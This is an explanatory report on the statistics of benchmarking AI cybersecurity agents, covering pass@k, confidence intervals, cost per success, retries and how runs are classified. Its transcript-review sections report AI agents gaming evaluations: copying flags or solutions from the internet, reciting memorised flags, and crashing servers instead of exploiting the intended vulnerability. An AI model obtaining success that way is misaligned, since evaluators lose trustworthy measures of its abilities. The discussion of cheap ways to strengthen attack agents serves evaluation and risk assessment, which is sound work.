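The example favours pairing because the second agent is at least as good as the first on every challenge. Pairing helps less when agents have different strengths. In Zhang and colleagues' original Cybench results, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus have almost identical averages when partial progress counts, 0.198 and 0.196. Yet GPT-4o got full marks on a website challenge where Claude 3 Opus got nothing. The two models may have had different strengths, or one of them may have been lucky, and a single attempt isn't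 enough to tell which.

Readers who see only the final scores can't do a paired comparison, but they can use Wang's rule of thumb. If one model answers a fraction A of N questions correctly, the standard error of the gap between its score and another model's is usually close to the square root of A(1 − A)/N. In the original Cybench results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 7 of 40 challenges and GPT-4o solved 5, a gap of 5 percentage points with a standard error of about 6 under this rule. Wang's data come mainly from other kinds of benchmark, so the rule is only a rough check for hacking benchmarks.

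Detecting small gaps requires a large benchmark. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes 969 independent questions, even without run noise, and recommends at least 1,000 for new benchmarks. In the 40-challenge example, the smallest gap an evaluator could detect 80% of the time is about 24 points with one run per challenge and about 8 points with ten.

### Challenges that resemble each other

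Forty challenges provide less information than forty independent ones would if they come in groups that an agent tends to solve or fail together. Miller found that the standard error on a reading test with several questions per text was three times as large when the calculation accounted for the grouping.

If a benchmark takes m challenges from each source, the variance of its score is about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the challenges were unrelated, where ρ measures how alike the results from one source are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested this formula on real results. The standard deviation of a score on 100 maths problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from its own template, but 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. Results on coding tasks from the same software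 project were much less alike, with a ρ of about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects were only as informative as 26 tasks picked at random.

If each of the four competitions behind Cybench supplied ten challenges, the set would be worth about 30 unrelated challenges at a ρ of 0.04 and 14 at a ρ of 0.2. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for hacking challenges. The reduction is probably larger for benchmarks that count parts of a challenge separately. The 171 Cybench subtasks in *CT0* come from at most 40 challenges, and an agent that misunderstands a target is likely to fail several of its subtasks. With a ρ of 0.5 within each challenge, the 171 subtasks would be worth about 65 independent ones.

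The usual corrections estimate ρ from the benchmark itself, which works badly when there are few sources. In Qiu's test with two software projects, one such method produced 95% intervals that contained the true score only 53% of the time. Taking ρ from the published results of other agents on the same benchmark raised that share to about 94%. Evaluators of hacking agents could do the same if more of them published their results for each challenge.

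These calculations don't account for the possibility that the whole pool of challenges is unrepresentative. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that standard methods, including Miller's, assume that the test data represent real use without defining that use. Zhang and colleagues did not draw their challenges at random from the systems that attackers target. The 5.2 points in the example describe how much the score might change with other challenges of the same kind, but the score on real targets could differ by much more.

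### Error bars for small benchmarks

The most common 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average score. Miller recommends it for benchmarks with many questions, where averages follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that it fails with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 small benchmarks with known true success rates. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

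The normal approximation fails most obviously at the extremes. If an agent solves 0 of 40 challenges, the approximation gives an interval from 0 to 0, implying no uncertainty, whereas the exact method gives 0 to 9%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 7 of 40, the approximation gives 6% to 29% and the Wilson method gives 9% to 32%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single score, which suit most hacking benchmarks better than Miller's formula does.

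All these intervals assume one result per challenge. When each challenge has several runs, Miller's solution is to average the runs of each challenge first and then calculate the standard error from those averages. With ten runs on each of 40 challenges, this gives a standard error of 5.5 points for the wider pool. Treating the runs as 400 independent results would give 2.4 points, which is too small for the wider pool and too large for the benchmark itself, where the correct figure is 1.8.

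Hierarchical models make fuller use of the runs by estimating each challenge's success rate together with the spread of rates across challenges, so that results on one challenge inform the estimates for the others. In the 40-challenge example, an estimate based only on a challenge's single run would be 0% after a failure and 100% after a success. But the challenges that the agent fails on one run have an average success rate of 22%, and those it solves average 67.5%. A hierarchical model pulls its estimates towards such values, less strongly as runs accumulate.

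*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that AISI researchers built for this purpose. It handles runs within challenges, challenges within topics and topics within broader fields, and its developers say that it gives stable estimates even from fewer than 20 data points. It also requires extra work and more assumptions, because users have to specify in advance which values they consider plausible and then check that the calculation worked. With very few runs, those assumptions can affect the answer considerably.

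A 2026 successor, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares the approach with three simpler methods. Methods that ignored the grouping of the data gave biased estimates that could suggest differences between models where there were none. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups. However, a model with strong assumptions can give stable estimates that are wrong. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) also separates random variation between runs from differences between tasks.

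Separating run noise from differences between challenges requires either more than one run per challenge or further assumptions. Sixteen successes in 40 single runs are equally consistent with an agent that has a 40% chance of solving each challenge and an agent that always solves the same 16 and never the others. Two runs per challenge are enough for a first estimate, because the variance from run noise is half the share of challenges on which the two runs disagree. In the example, they would disagree on about 26% of challenges, which gives the correct value of 0.13.

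*Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a Stanford student project by Ho, ran four models once on each of two targets, a business website and a simulated water-treatment plant, and scored how safely they worked. Ho attributes 75% of the variance in scores to differences between models and 22% to models doing better on one target than on the other. Because each model ran only once per target, an unknown part of that 22% may be random variation between runs.

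## Success in one attempt, success in several, and cost per success

When evaluators run a challenge several times, the way they summarise the results can make the same agent look weak or strong. The right summary depends on what happens after a failure, especially whether the person using the agent can try again.

### Three questions about the same agent

Pass@1 is the probability that a single run succeeds. For one challenge, it equals the success rate per run, p.

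Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It is the relevant measure for an attacker who can try k times and needs to get in only once. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The probability that all k runs succeed is p^k, which some papers write as pass^k. It matters to a user who needs reliability, such as a company that wants an agent to test its systems every night.

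With p = 0.1, pass@12 is 1 − 0.9^12 = 72%, so an attacker who can run the agent twelve times will probably succeed at least once, even though each run has a 90% chance of failing. An agent with p = 0.9 has only a 28% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. The last row of the table shows the example agent from the previous section, which succeeds in 90% of runs on ten challenges, 50% on another ten and 10% on the remaining twenty.

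| Success rate per run | Pass@3 | Pass@12 | All 3 succeed | All 12 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 72% | 0.1% | practically 0% |
| 50% | 88% | 99.98% | 13% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 99.9% | practically 100% | 73% | 28% |
| 40% on average over 40 challenges | 60% | 86% | 21% | 7% |

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of its challenges' pass@k values, and you can't calculate it from the average success rate. For the example agent, putting the 40% average into the formula gives a pass@3 of 78%, but the correct figure is 60%. Retries add little on challenges the agent nearly always solves, and a few are often not enough on those it nearly always fails.

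OpenAI's figures for SRE-Bench, reported in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, show the same effect. The benchmark tests whether models can work out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four attempts. If it had a 55.9% chance on every task, four independent attempts would have solved 96%, so it must have a very low success rate on many tasks. GPT-6 Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, which means retries removed more than nine tenths of its failures but less than a third of Sol's.

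### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs

The standard formula for estimating pass@k from n runs with c successes is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only failures.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 2 of 10 runs and the evaluator wants pass@5. Of the 252 possible sets of five runs, 56 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 78%. Inserting the observed rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives 67%.

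The standard formula is unbiased, meaning its estimates are correct on average over many repetitions. Inserting the observed rate for p instead gives estimates that are too low on average. If the true p is 20%, pass@5 is 67%, but estimates made this way from many sets of ten runs would average 59%.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. If 2 of 10 runs succeed, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 3% to 56%, which corresponds to a pass@5 of 12% to 98%.

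If c of n runs succeeded, C(c, k) / C(n, k) estimates the probability that k runs all succeed. With 8 successes in 10 runs, the estimate for five runs is 22%. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power gives 0.8^5 ≈ 33%, but this method overestimates the probability on average.

Two failed runs cannot yield an estimate of pass@12, because they contain no group of twelve. No other formula based on two runs can be unbiased, because the average of its estimates depends on p and p² at most, while pass@12 depends on powers of p up to the twelfth. Using the observed success rate of 0% as p would give a pass@12 of 0%, but two failures are compatible with a p as high as 84%, at which pass@12 is practically 100%.

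Twelve runs are enough to calculate pass@12, but they give only one observation of whether a set of twelve attempts contains a success. If all twelve fail, the estimate is 0%, but the exact confidence interval extends to 97.5%.

### How evaluators report repeated runs

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists how many attempts earlier evaluations allowed: 3 in the original Cybench paper, 10 in a joint UK and US government test of OpenAI's o1, 12 in OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, and 30 in Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An agent with a 10% chance of solving each challenge on any one attempt would score about 27% with 3 attempts per challenge and 96% with 30.

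OpenAI calculated its pass@12 from 16 runs per challenge. By the standard formula, one success in 16 gives a pass@12 of 75%, and two successes give 95%. The overall score is therefore close to the share of challenges the model solved at least once. This is useful to a developer who wants to know what a persistent attacker could achieve, but readers can learn little from it about the typical run.

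Other scores in the same documents may measure different things. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers' tests and lists pass@12 for hacking challenges but pass@1 for many tests of AI self-improvement.

A pass@1 score can also be an average over several runs. OpenAI calculated pass@1 for o3 and o4-mini on a software-repair benchmark by averaging four attempts per task. In sabotage tests described in the card's appendix, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research took each model's best score from up to five attempts. Some models had only one attempt, which put them at a disadvantage.

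More recent hacking results are often averages over several runs. Anthropic reports pass@1 on 35 of the challenges in Zhang and colleagues' Cybench, with 30 runs per challenge for Claude Opus 4.6 and 10 for Mythos Preview. Both models scored 1.00. The Decoder reports that AISI averages success rates over its 95 capture-the-flag tasks and that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the hardest level. OpenAI reports SRE-Bench results for both the first attempt and the best of four.

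However, the labels are not consistent. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) writes pass@1 with a subscript of 100 for single challenges and 200 for cyber ranges.

Liu and colleagues use "Pass@3" for two different measures in AgentCyberRange. Their "Pass@3 (Avg.)" is the average success rate over three runs, which others would call pass@1. Their "Pass@3 (Max)" counts a vulnerability as solved if any of the three runs exploited it, which is the usual meaning of pass@3. The table shows GPT-5.5's results on the benchmark's 110 web vulnerabilities.

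| Measure | Label in the paper | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One run | Pass@1 | 19.1% |
| Average of three runs | Pass@3 (Avg.) | 16.1% |
| Success in at least one of three runs | Pass@3 (Max) | 28.2% |
| Success in all three runs | none | 4.5% |

(The last figure follows from the others. The model found 31 vulnerabilities at least once and 17 at least twice, and an average of 16.1% means 53 finds in total, so it must have found 5 of them in all three runs.)

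GPT-5.5 solves 16.1% of the web tasks according to the paper's abstract, and 28.18% according to its summary of findings. Both figures are correct but use different measures, so a reader comparing papers could easily match the wrong ones. For example, Qwen-3.7-Max's pass@3 of 20.9% is higher than GPT-5.5's score on one run or its average over three. When both models' runs are averaged, GPT-5.5 is clearly ahead, at 16.1% against 12.4%.

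A pass@3 score cannot be converted into a pass@1 score either. An agent with a pass@3 of 50% may solve the same half of the challenges every time, which gives a pass@1 of 50%, or it may have about a 21% chance of solving each challenge, which gives a pass@1 of about 21%. The ranking of two models can also depend on the measure. In the web tests, GLM-5.1 beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro on one run, tied with it on the average of three, and lost to it on the best of three.

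### Two passes of a plain agent

Many hacking agents add specialised planning, memory or several cooperating models to an ordinary language model. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary tested how much these additions contribute in *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026). They ran Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, twice on the 104 web challenges of the XBOW benchmark and compared its results with those published for specialised systems.

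With GPT-5, Codex solved 70 challenges in each pass. It solved 59 challenges both times and 22 only once, so its results varied a lot despite the identical totals. In total, it solved 81 challenges in at least one pass, a measure called union coverage. MAPTA, a specialised system that also uses GPT-5, had solved 80. With GPT-5.2, Codex solved 92 challenges (88.5%) across two passes, compared with the 85% reported for the PentestGPT V2 system.

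Repeated runs of a plain agent can therefore match specialised systems in union coverage. But the plain agent's score counts success in either of two attempts (pass@2), so it doesn't show that the agent is as good. On a single attempt, it scored an average of 9.6 percentage points lower than MAPTA and 5.2 lower than PentestGPT V2. Dhakal and colleagues report the two comparisons separately and caution that they did not rerun the specialised systems.

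Comparing costs is fairer. Two passes of Codex with GPT-5 cost about $55, while MAPTA's published total was $21. An attacker would retry only the failures, which would reduce the Codex total to roughly $41, based on its average costs for solved and failed runs. Codex would still cost almost twice as much as MAPTA and solve one more challenge, and a second run of MAPTA would probably have solved more challenges too.

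Retries also don't always make up for a weaker agent. Pi, another general coding agent, solved 65 challenges in two passes that cost $24 together, while Codex solved 70 in a single pass for $28.

### What a success costs

In *When Success Rates Mislead*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, argues that a low success rate can be falsely reassuring. It proposes measuring the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. If an average run costs $1 and one in a hundred succeeds, an attacker who keeps trying can expect to spend about $100.

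On one of Irregular's own challenges, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. On another, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat such challenges as practically solved, since many criminals could afford these sums.

Expected cost per success is unstable when successes are rare. Irregular does not say how many runs it did, but a 4.16% success rate would fit one success in 24. If so, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could be anywhere from about $190 to $38,000. A second success in those 24 runs would have halved the estimated cost to $482.

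Cost per success is undefined when no run succeeds, because it divides by zero. If p really is 4.16%, this would happen in 36% of 24-run experiments, and 36% of attackers would likewise spend the "expected" $965 on 24 runs without succeeding. For unsolved challenges, Irregular recommends stating how much the evaluator spent before giving up. An evaluator can also calculate a minimum cost per success. After 24 failures, p may be as high as 14%, so at $40 per run the minimum is about $280.

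Cost per success also depends on when the evaluator stops a run. Successful runs end when they reach the goal, but failed ones often continue to the limit. In Irregular's second example, successful runs cost $7.15 on average, compared with $40.18 for all runs. If there was one success in 24, stopping every run at $7.15 would have reduced the cost per success from $965 to about $172. An attacker would not know the best cutoff in advance, but the published figure may still be far above the lowest possible cost.

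Cost per success is most useful for one challenge at a time. Across a whole benchmark, it can favour an agent that solves the easy challenges and stops early on the rest. In the XBOW tests, the coding agent OpenCode spent about $0.21 per solved challenge and Codex about $0.40, although Codex solved around 14 more challenges per pass.

### When retries are not free

Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* applies the argument to ten websites that the companies modelled on real incidents. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all solved the same nine. On three of these, they succeeded in only 30% to 60% of runs. The article counts them as solved because four or five runs would probably produce a success, each run costs about $2, and that number of attempts is unlikely to set off alarms.

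At a success rate of 30%, at least one of five runs succeeds 83% of the time, and at 60% this rises to 99%. The expected cost per success is between about $3 and $7. But the task is "solved" only for someone who can retry. Even at a 60% success rate, the chance that all five runs succeed is 8%.

The claim about alarms is a judgement, and Wiz Research and Irregular report no test of it. A simple model can estimate its importance. Suppose that each run succeeds with probability p, and that each failed run has a probability d of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out. If a failure goes unnoticed, the attacker tries again. The probability of eventually succeeding is then p / (p + (1 − p)d).

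| Success rate per run | 1% of failures detected | 10% detected | 50% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99% | 94% | 75% |
| 30% | 98% | 81% | 46% |
| 4.16% | 81% | 30% | 8% |

The argument for counting a challenge as solved therefore holds up fairly well at success rates of 30% to 60%, unless failures are often detected. At 4%, it depends almost entirely on attackers going unnoticed. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested repeatedly triggered decoy services and left warnings in the logs. Some of the ranges had a simulated defender that reacted to noisy scans and repeated failed logins.

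Irregular accepts that cost matters less when a failed attempt could alert defenders or close off the attack. Its argument is mainly about criminals who attack many systems and need only a few successes. These attackers can move on after a failure, but their success rate is an average over all the systems they try, including many that lack the weakness. When the agents in the joint study had to search the whole domain that hosted the challenges, each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, and they no longer found all nine flags.

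Retries help only if a new run might do something different. On one of the three less reliable challenges, the agents failed whenever the list of folder names they made lacked the right one, and a new run could produce a better list. On the unsolved tenth challenge, the necessary information was in public code repositories, and the agents didn't look there in any run.

### Retries and other improvements on a fixed budget

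Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset or copy from those that change with every attempt. An attacker can analyse a program on their own computer as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after several wrong passwords. For targets that cannot be reset, Wei and colleagues set k, the number of attempts, to 1, so only pass@1 counts.

The researchers tested how much an attacker could improve an agent with 8 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, for less than $36. The agent used the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder and got no help from people or stronger models. It attempted 36 challenges from a hacking competition for high school students. Before any improvements, its pass@1 was 58%. Besides plain retries, the researchers tried allowing more rounds per run, rewriting the prompt after each failure, training the model on its own successes and having it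 redesign its scaffold.

When the target could be reset, the best method raised the score by more than 40% relative to the starting score, to above 81%. The starting score is pass@1, but the final score is pass@k. Comparing them is a fair measure of what an attacker gets for the money, but it doesn't mean that single runs became 40% more successful.

Rewriting the prompt after each failed run worked best. The model read the record of what it had done and added advice for the next attempt, which solved more challenges than the same number of plain retries. Because each run depended on the previous ones, the standard pass@k formula did not apply, so the researchers counted the challenges solved within k attempts. Ordinary pass@k, which measures plain retries, may therefore underestimate what an attacker who learns from failures can do.

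Plain retries and longer runs also helped, with diminishing returns. Extra rounds did little for agents that got stuck repeating the same command. Training on 33 successful runs improved results on new challenges, but longer training made the model's attempts more alike. On the challenges that supplied the training runs, longer training raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for larger k. A model can therefore become more useful to someone who has one attempt while becoming less useful to an attacker who can make many.

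These gains may differ in size for current models or harder targets, since the experiment used one fairly small model and 36 easy challenges. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators increase the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and that they show it has stopped.

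## Which runs count as successes and failures

To calculate a success rate, an evaluator has to decide which runs are successes, which are failures, and which don't test the agent's ability. In a large sample, a few wrong decisions hardly matter. If one of 50 successes in 100 runs turns out to be false, the rate falls from 50% to 49%. With one success in two runs, the same mistake lowers the rate from 50% to zero and leaves no evidence that the agent can solve the challenge. Wrongly counting a run as a failure is just as serious. If an agent's only run ends in a server crash, the log shows a 0 even though the agent was never properly tested.

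### How runs end

| What happened | What the run shows | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reached the goal by attacking the target | It can solve the challenge | Success |
| The agent gave up or wrongly declared itself finished | It failed with this scaffold | Failure |
| The model refused the task | It declined under this prompt | Failure if the question is what users can get from the model, no evidence about skill |
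| The run used up its budget | No success within the limit | Failure at that budget |
| The model's server or the test environment failed | Little or nothing about the agent | Invalid: repeat or exclude |
| The challenge was unsolvable | Nothing about the agent | Invalid: remove the challenge for every agent |
| The agent got the flag by a route the challenge was not meant to test | It can get this flag, but may lack the skill | Report separately |

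Even a valid failure may be partly due to the scaffold. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone does not show whether the same model would solve more tasks with more engineering effort.

### Server failures and the case of Claude Sonnet 4

In the 400-run study, Erdem recorded 61 full successes in 100 runs with Claude Sonnet 4, and server overload cut short the other 39. If those 39 count as failures, Claude's success rate is 61%, and it ranks second to Gemini, which has 85%. If they are excluded, Claude succeeded in all 61 remaining runs, or 100% (exact interval 94% to 100%), and ranks first.

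An earlier draft reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude from the same logs. The scaffold caused the mistake by storing the label "refused" for almost any error from Anthropic's server. Of Claude's 1,135 calls to the server, 91 returned an overload error. These errors occurred in 42 of the 100 runs, which is presumably where the 42% came from. Three of the 42 runs recovered and succeeded, which leaves the 39. The scaffold never retried a call unchanged after an overload error. If the error came in the first two rounds, it sent a reminder that the test was authorised, and if the error came later, it ended the run.

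Erdem withdrew the refusal rate after checking the logs. All 91 entries contained the same overload message and no text from the model. The errors came back after half a second on average, while Claude's real responses took 2.2 to 5 seconds. In one run, Claude had already worked on the attack for four rounds under the same instructions when the error occurred. Other developers reported the same errors at the time.

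Excluding an interrupted run is fair if the interruption had nothing to do with how the run would have turned out. Even an outside cause can be related to the outcome, because longer runs are more likely to be interrupted. Suppose each call has an 8% chance of an error that ends the run, and an agent would succeed half the time without these errors. If a success takes 16 calls and a failure takes 25, then 26% of the would-be successes finish, but only 12% of the would-be failures do. Among the finished runs, 68% are successes, so excluding the interrupted runs overstates the agent's 50% success rate.

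This bias is probably small for Claude. Of the 39 interrupted runs, 32 lasted only about three rounds on average, and the other seven had already compromised one or two of the three services. No uninterrupted run failed. Even if a failing run had been only half as likely as a successful one to avoid interruption by the overload, the lower end of the interval would fall from 94% to about 89%. An evaluator who wants to assume nothing can report both extremes, 61% if all 39 runs would have failed and 100% if all would have succeeded.

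The rule for excluding runs should also apply to successes. An evaluator who checks only failed runs for technical faults will discard some failures but no successes, which raises the success rate. Erdem's count of 61 includes three runs that succeeded despite an overload error. Excluding every run with an error would give 58 of 58, so the success rate is 100% either way, but with only two or three runs the inconsistency could easily change it.

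Repeating invalid runs preserves the planned sample size, but it can introduce the same bias. In its tests outside cybersecurity, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* repeated any run in which a single model response took longer than 90 minutes. That is fair if the server caused the delay, but if the model was slow because it was working on a hard problem, repeating the run replaces a difficult attempt with an easier one.

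### Refusals

A real refusal comes from the model, so evaluators can't treat it like a server failure. If they want to know what criminals could get from a public chatbot, they should count the refusal as a failure under that prompt, though another wording might have worked. The run doesn't show how skilled the model is, so evaluators who want to measure skill should test a version without the safeguards, if the developer provides one.

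Excluding refusals is especially risky when a model refuses some challenges more often than others. Suppose a model solves eight of ten easy challenges, then refuses eight of ten hard ones and fails the other two. Its success rate is 8 of 20, or 40%, but excluding the refusals raises it to 8 of 12, or 67%, because that removes most of the hard challenges from the sample.

Software can also miss refusals. Erdem's scaffold detected them from the provider's signals or from a label in the model's response, but not from ordinary prose, so he searched all of Claude's logs for typical refusal phrases and found none. Across the 400 runs, no model kept refusing after the scaffold's reminder that the test was authorised. The instructions had already described the work as authorised, so this result is weak evidence of how the models would respond to other requests.

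### Broken targets and unsolvable challenges

The test environment can produce false failures and false successes. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe repairs to their benchmark of real web vulnerabilities. In the old version, the result could depend on whether the web application or the grading software started first. On two tasks, the grader counted a failed login as a success.

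A challenge can also be impossible if, for instance, a file is missing or the target doesn't respond. If four of 40 challenges are impossible, an agent that solves 16 scores 40%, but it has solved 44% of the 36 possible ones. The error is larger for claims about a single challenge, since even repeated failures on an impossible challenge aren't evidence about the agent's ability.

AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, a software package for building such tests, promotes checking that tasks can be solved. The most direct check is to run a known solution in the environment the agent will use. Running it again after the test would show whether the target broke in the meantime.

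Other agents' results are a poor way to check whether a challenge works. In the August 2026 study by Milner and colleagues, all six models failed to find the flag in 44 of the 240 challenges. Those challenges may be very hard or broken, and six failures are not enough to tell which. A recovered flag does not prove that the target worked either. In two of the study's runs, the agent could not reach the material it was supposed to attack but produced the correct flag anyway. DeepSeek V4 Pro called the challenge well known and gave the flag without running anything. Claude Opus 4.8 found the organisers' solution online. The usual scoring counts both runs as successes, although the environment had failed.

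### False successes in transcript reviews

A transcript is the full log of a run, including the agent's commands and their output. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old transcripts for cheating and published the results in late 2025. It used language models as reviewers because there were too many transcripts for people to read. CAISI gave the models a list of known kinds of cheating for each benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude, and a category for anything else. People then checked every case of successful cheating that the models reported.

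On the 40 Cybench challenges, the review found three cases in which GPT-5 used a flag or solution from the internet, one for o3, an older OpenAI model, and none for the other models. These counts can't be compared as rates because the number of runs per challenge varied between models. CAISI also warns that its reviewers may have missed cases. Separately, agents found a Cybench flag that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. All the models also tried to guess flags, but none succeeded.

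CAISI found another kind of false success on its own version of CVE-Bench. The grader checks whether the agent has caused a certain effect on the target, such as making a server unresponsive. Several models caused the effect without using the task's intended vulnerability, in one case by overloading the server with data.

Real attackers take the easiest route too, which is a good reason to give credit to an agent that breaks in through an unplanned weakness in the target itself. That reasoning doesn't extend to using a published contest solution or a flag in a test file, since real targets have neither. Overloading a server is a real attack, but it doesn't show that the agent can exploit the vulnerability in question.

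More runs do not correct errors in how a grader defines success. Zhu and colleagues noticed that an agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model, kept succeeding at a complex task. The task was to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but the agent was contacting the server directly. Ten such runs would give 10 successes out of 10 and an exact 95% confidence interval of 69% to 100%, although none of them demonstrated the skill. Closing this loophole, which affected three tasks, lowered agents' success rates by up to 10%. On nine other tasks, the grader had counted traces of an attempted database attack as success. Requiring agents to extract actual data lowered success rates by up to 32.5%.

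### How six models obtained their flags

Milner and colleagues examined every recovered flag, not just those from suspected cheating. The challenges came from four benchmarks, including Cybench, and all the models used the same scaffold. Two judge models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled each step of a run by phase and technique. The researchers then established where the flag first appeared and whether the agent had carried out a real attack on the target before then. If a flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning, human experts decided where it had come from.

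After excluding 47 runs that they could not evaluate, the researchers had 1,056 recovered flags.

| Origin of the flag | Share of recovered flags |
|---|---|
| The agent carried out an attack and then saw the flag | 72.9% |
| The agent worked out the flag by reasoning, as human experts confirmed | 10.9% |
| Neither an attack nor a valid derivation supported the flag | 16.2% |

In 151 cases of unsupported flags, the challenge exposed the flag without a demonstrated attack, and in only 17 had the model remembered the flag or looked it up. Most of the unsupported flags therefore did not come from cheating in the usual sense. This helps explain why Milner and colleagues found unsupported flags far more often than CAISI found cheating, although the two reviews also covered different models.

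The share of successes not supported by their transcripts ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny, a small set of challenges, to 31.0% on Cybench. If someone reports only one successful Cybench run, there is roughly a 31% chance that its transcript would not support the success, assuming the agent behaves like those in the study.

Counting only flags that followed an attack lowers each model's score by 17.4% to 22.6%. The drop overstates the problem because the stricter count also excludes flags that agents worked out legitimately. It also changes how the models rank. The correlation between the old and new rankings is 0.60 overall, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It is 0.88 on Cybench, where the order hardly changes despite the many unsupported flags, and −0.06 on the challenges from Hack The Box, a training platform.

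Evaluators have to judge each run, not just remove a few bad challenges. A third of the challenges with at least one recovered flag have both supported and unsupported recoveries, even when valid derivations count as support. Simple keyword searches don't help. A search based on the command that first revealed the flag marked 29.0% of the unsupported flags as suspicious, but also 28.2% of the flags won by attack.

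The judges' verdicts are also uncertain. The judges had no reference solutions, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, was also a tested model. Security researchers who rechecked 92 cases without seeing the verdicts agreed with 93.5% of the supported successes and 86.7% of the cases without a demonstrated attack. Those percentages match 72 of 77 and 13 of 15. With only 15 cases, the second figure has an exact 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 98%. The 16.2% is a reasonable but imprecise estimate of the size of the problem.

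### Runs that reach their budget limit

When a run stops at its budget limit, nobody knows whether the agent would have succeeded with a larger budget, or how much more it would have needed. Statisticians call this censoring. It also happens in a medical study that ends after five years, when researchers know that some patients survived at least that long, but not how much longer they lived.

Each run in a test with a token budget shows only whether the agent succeeds within that budget. An agent that fails might have succeeded with more tokens, or might never have. The test therefore estimates the success rate at that budget, which cannot fall as the budget increases, provided that the agent does not change its behaviour because of the limit.

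A run that reached its limit should count as a failure at that budget. Excluding such runs would bias the result, because slow runs would more often have failed anyway. In Erdem's study, excluding the 23 failures in which GPT-4o-mini ran out of rounds would raise its success rate from 56% to 73%.

Only the runs that hit the round limit could have ended differently with more rounds. In the others, the agent had already given up or declared itself finished. The number of runs that hit the limit is therefore an upper bound on how many additional successes more rounds could have produced in the same 100 runs.

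| Model | Successes within 25 rounds | Failures at the limit | Most successes possible with more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 7 | 92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 23 | 79 |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 3 | 28 |

GPT-4o-mini would still have been behind Gemini even if all 23 of its stopped runs had succeeded. Readers can work this out only if the evaluator reports how each run ended.

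### What larger budgets changed in AISI's tests

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, Mythos Preview would have completed it in 0 of 10 runs instead of 3. AISI tested two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, only up to 10 million tokens, so their failures cannot be compared with the later completions at 100 million.

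*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that three of five models were still completing more steps in the range as they approached the limit of 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it could get no further and the newer version of Mythos Preview probably because it had already completed most of the attack. A flat curve therefore doesn't always mean that a model is weak. It can also result from another limit, such as a cap on the number of rounds.

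AISI's shorter tasks show the same effect. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Runs with the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. In another AISI test, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every run of five of the six longest tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and it also solved the sixth on every run when the limit was removed.

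Low token limits affect long tasks most, because agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a low limit also makes progress look slower.

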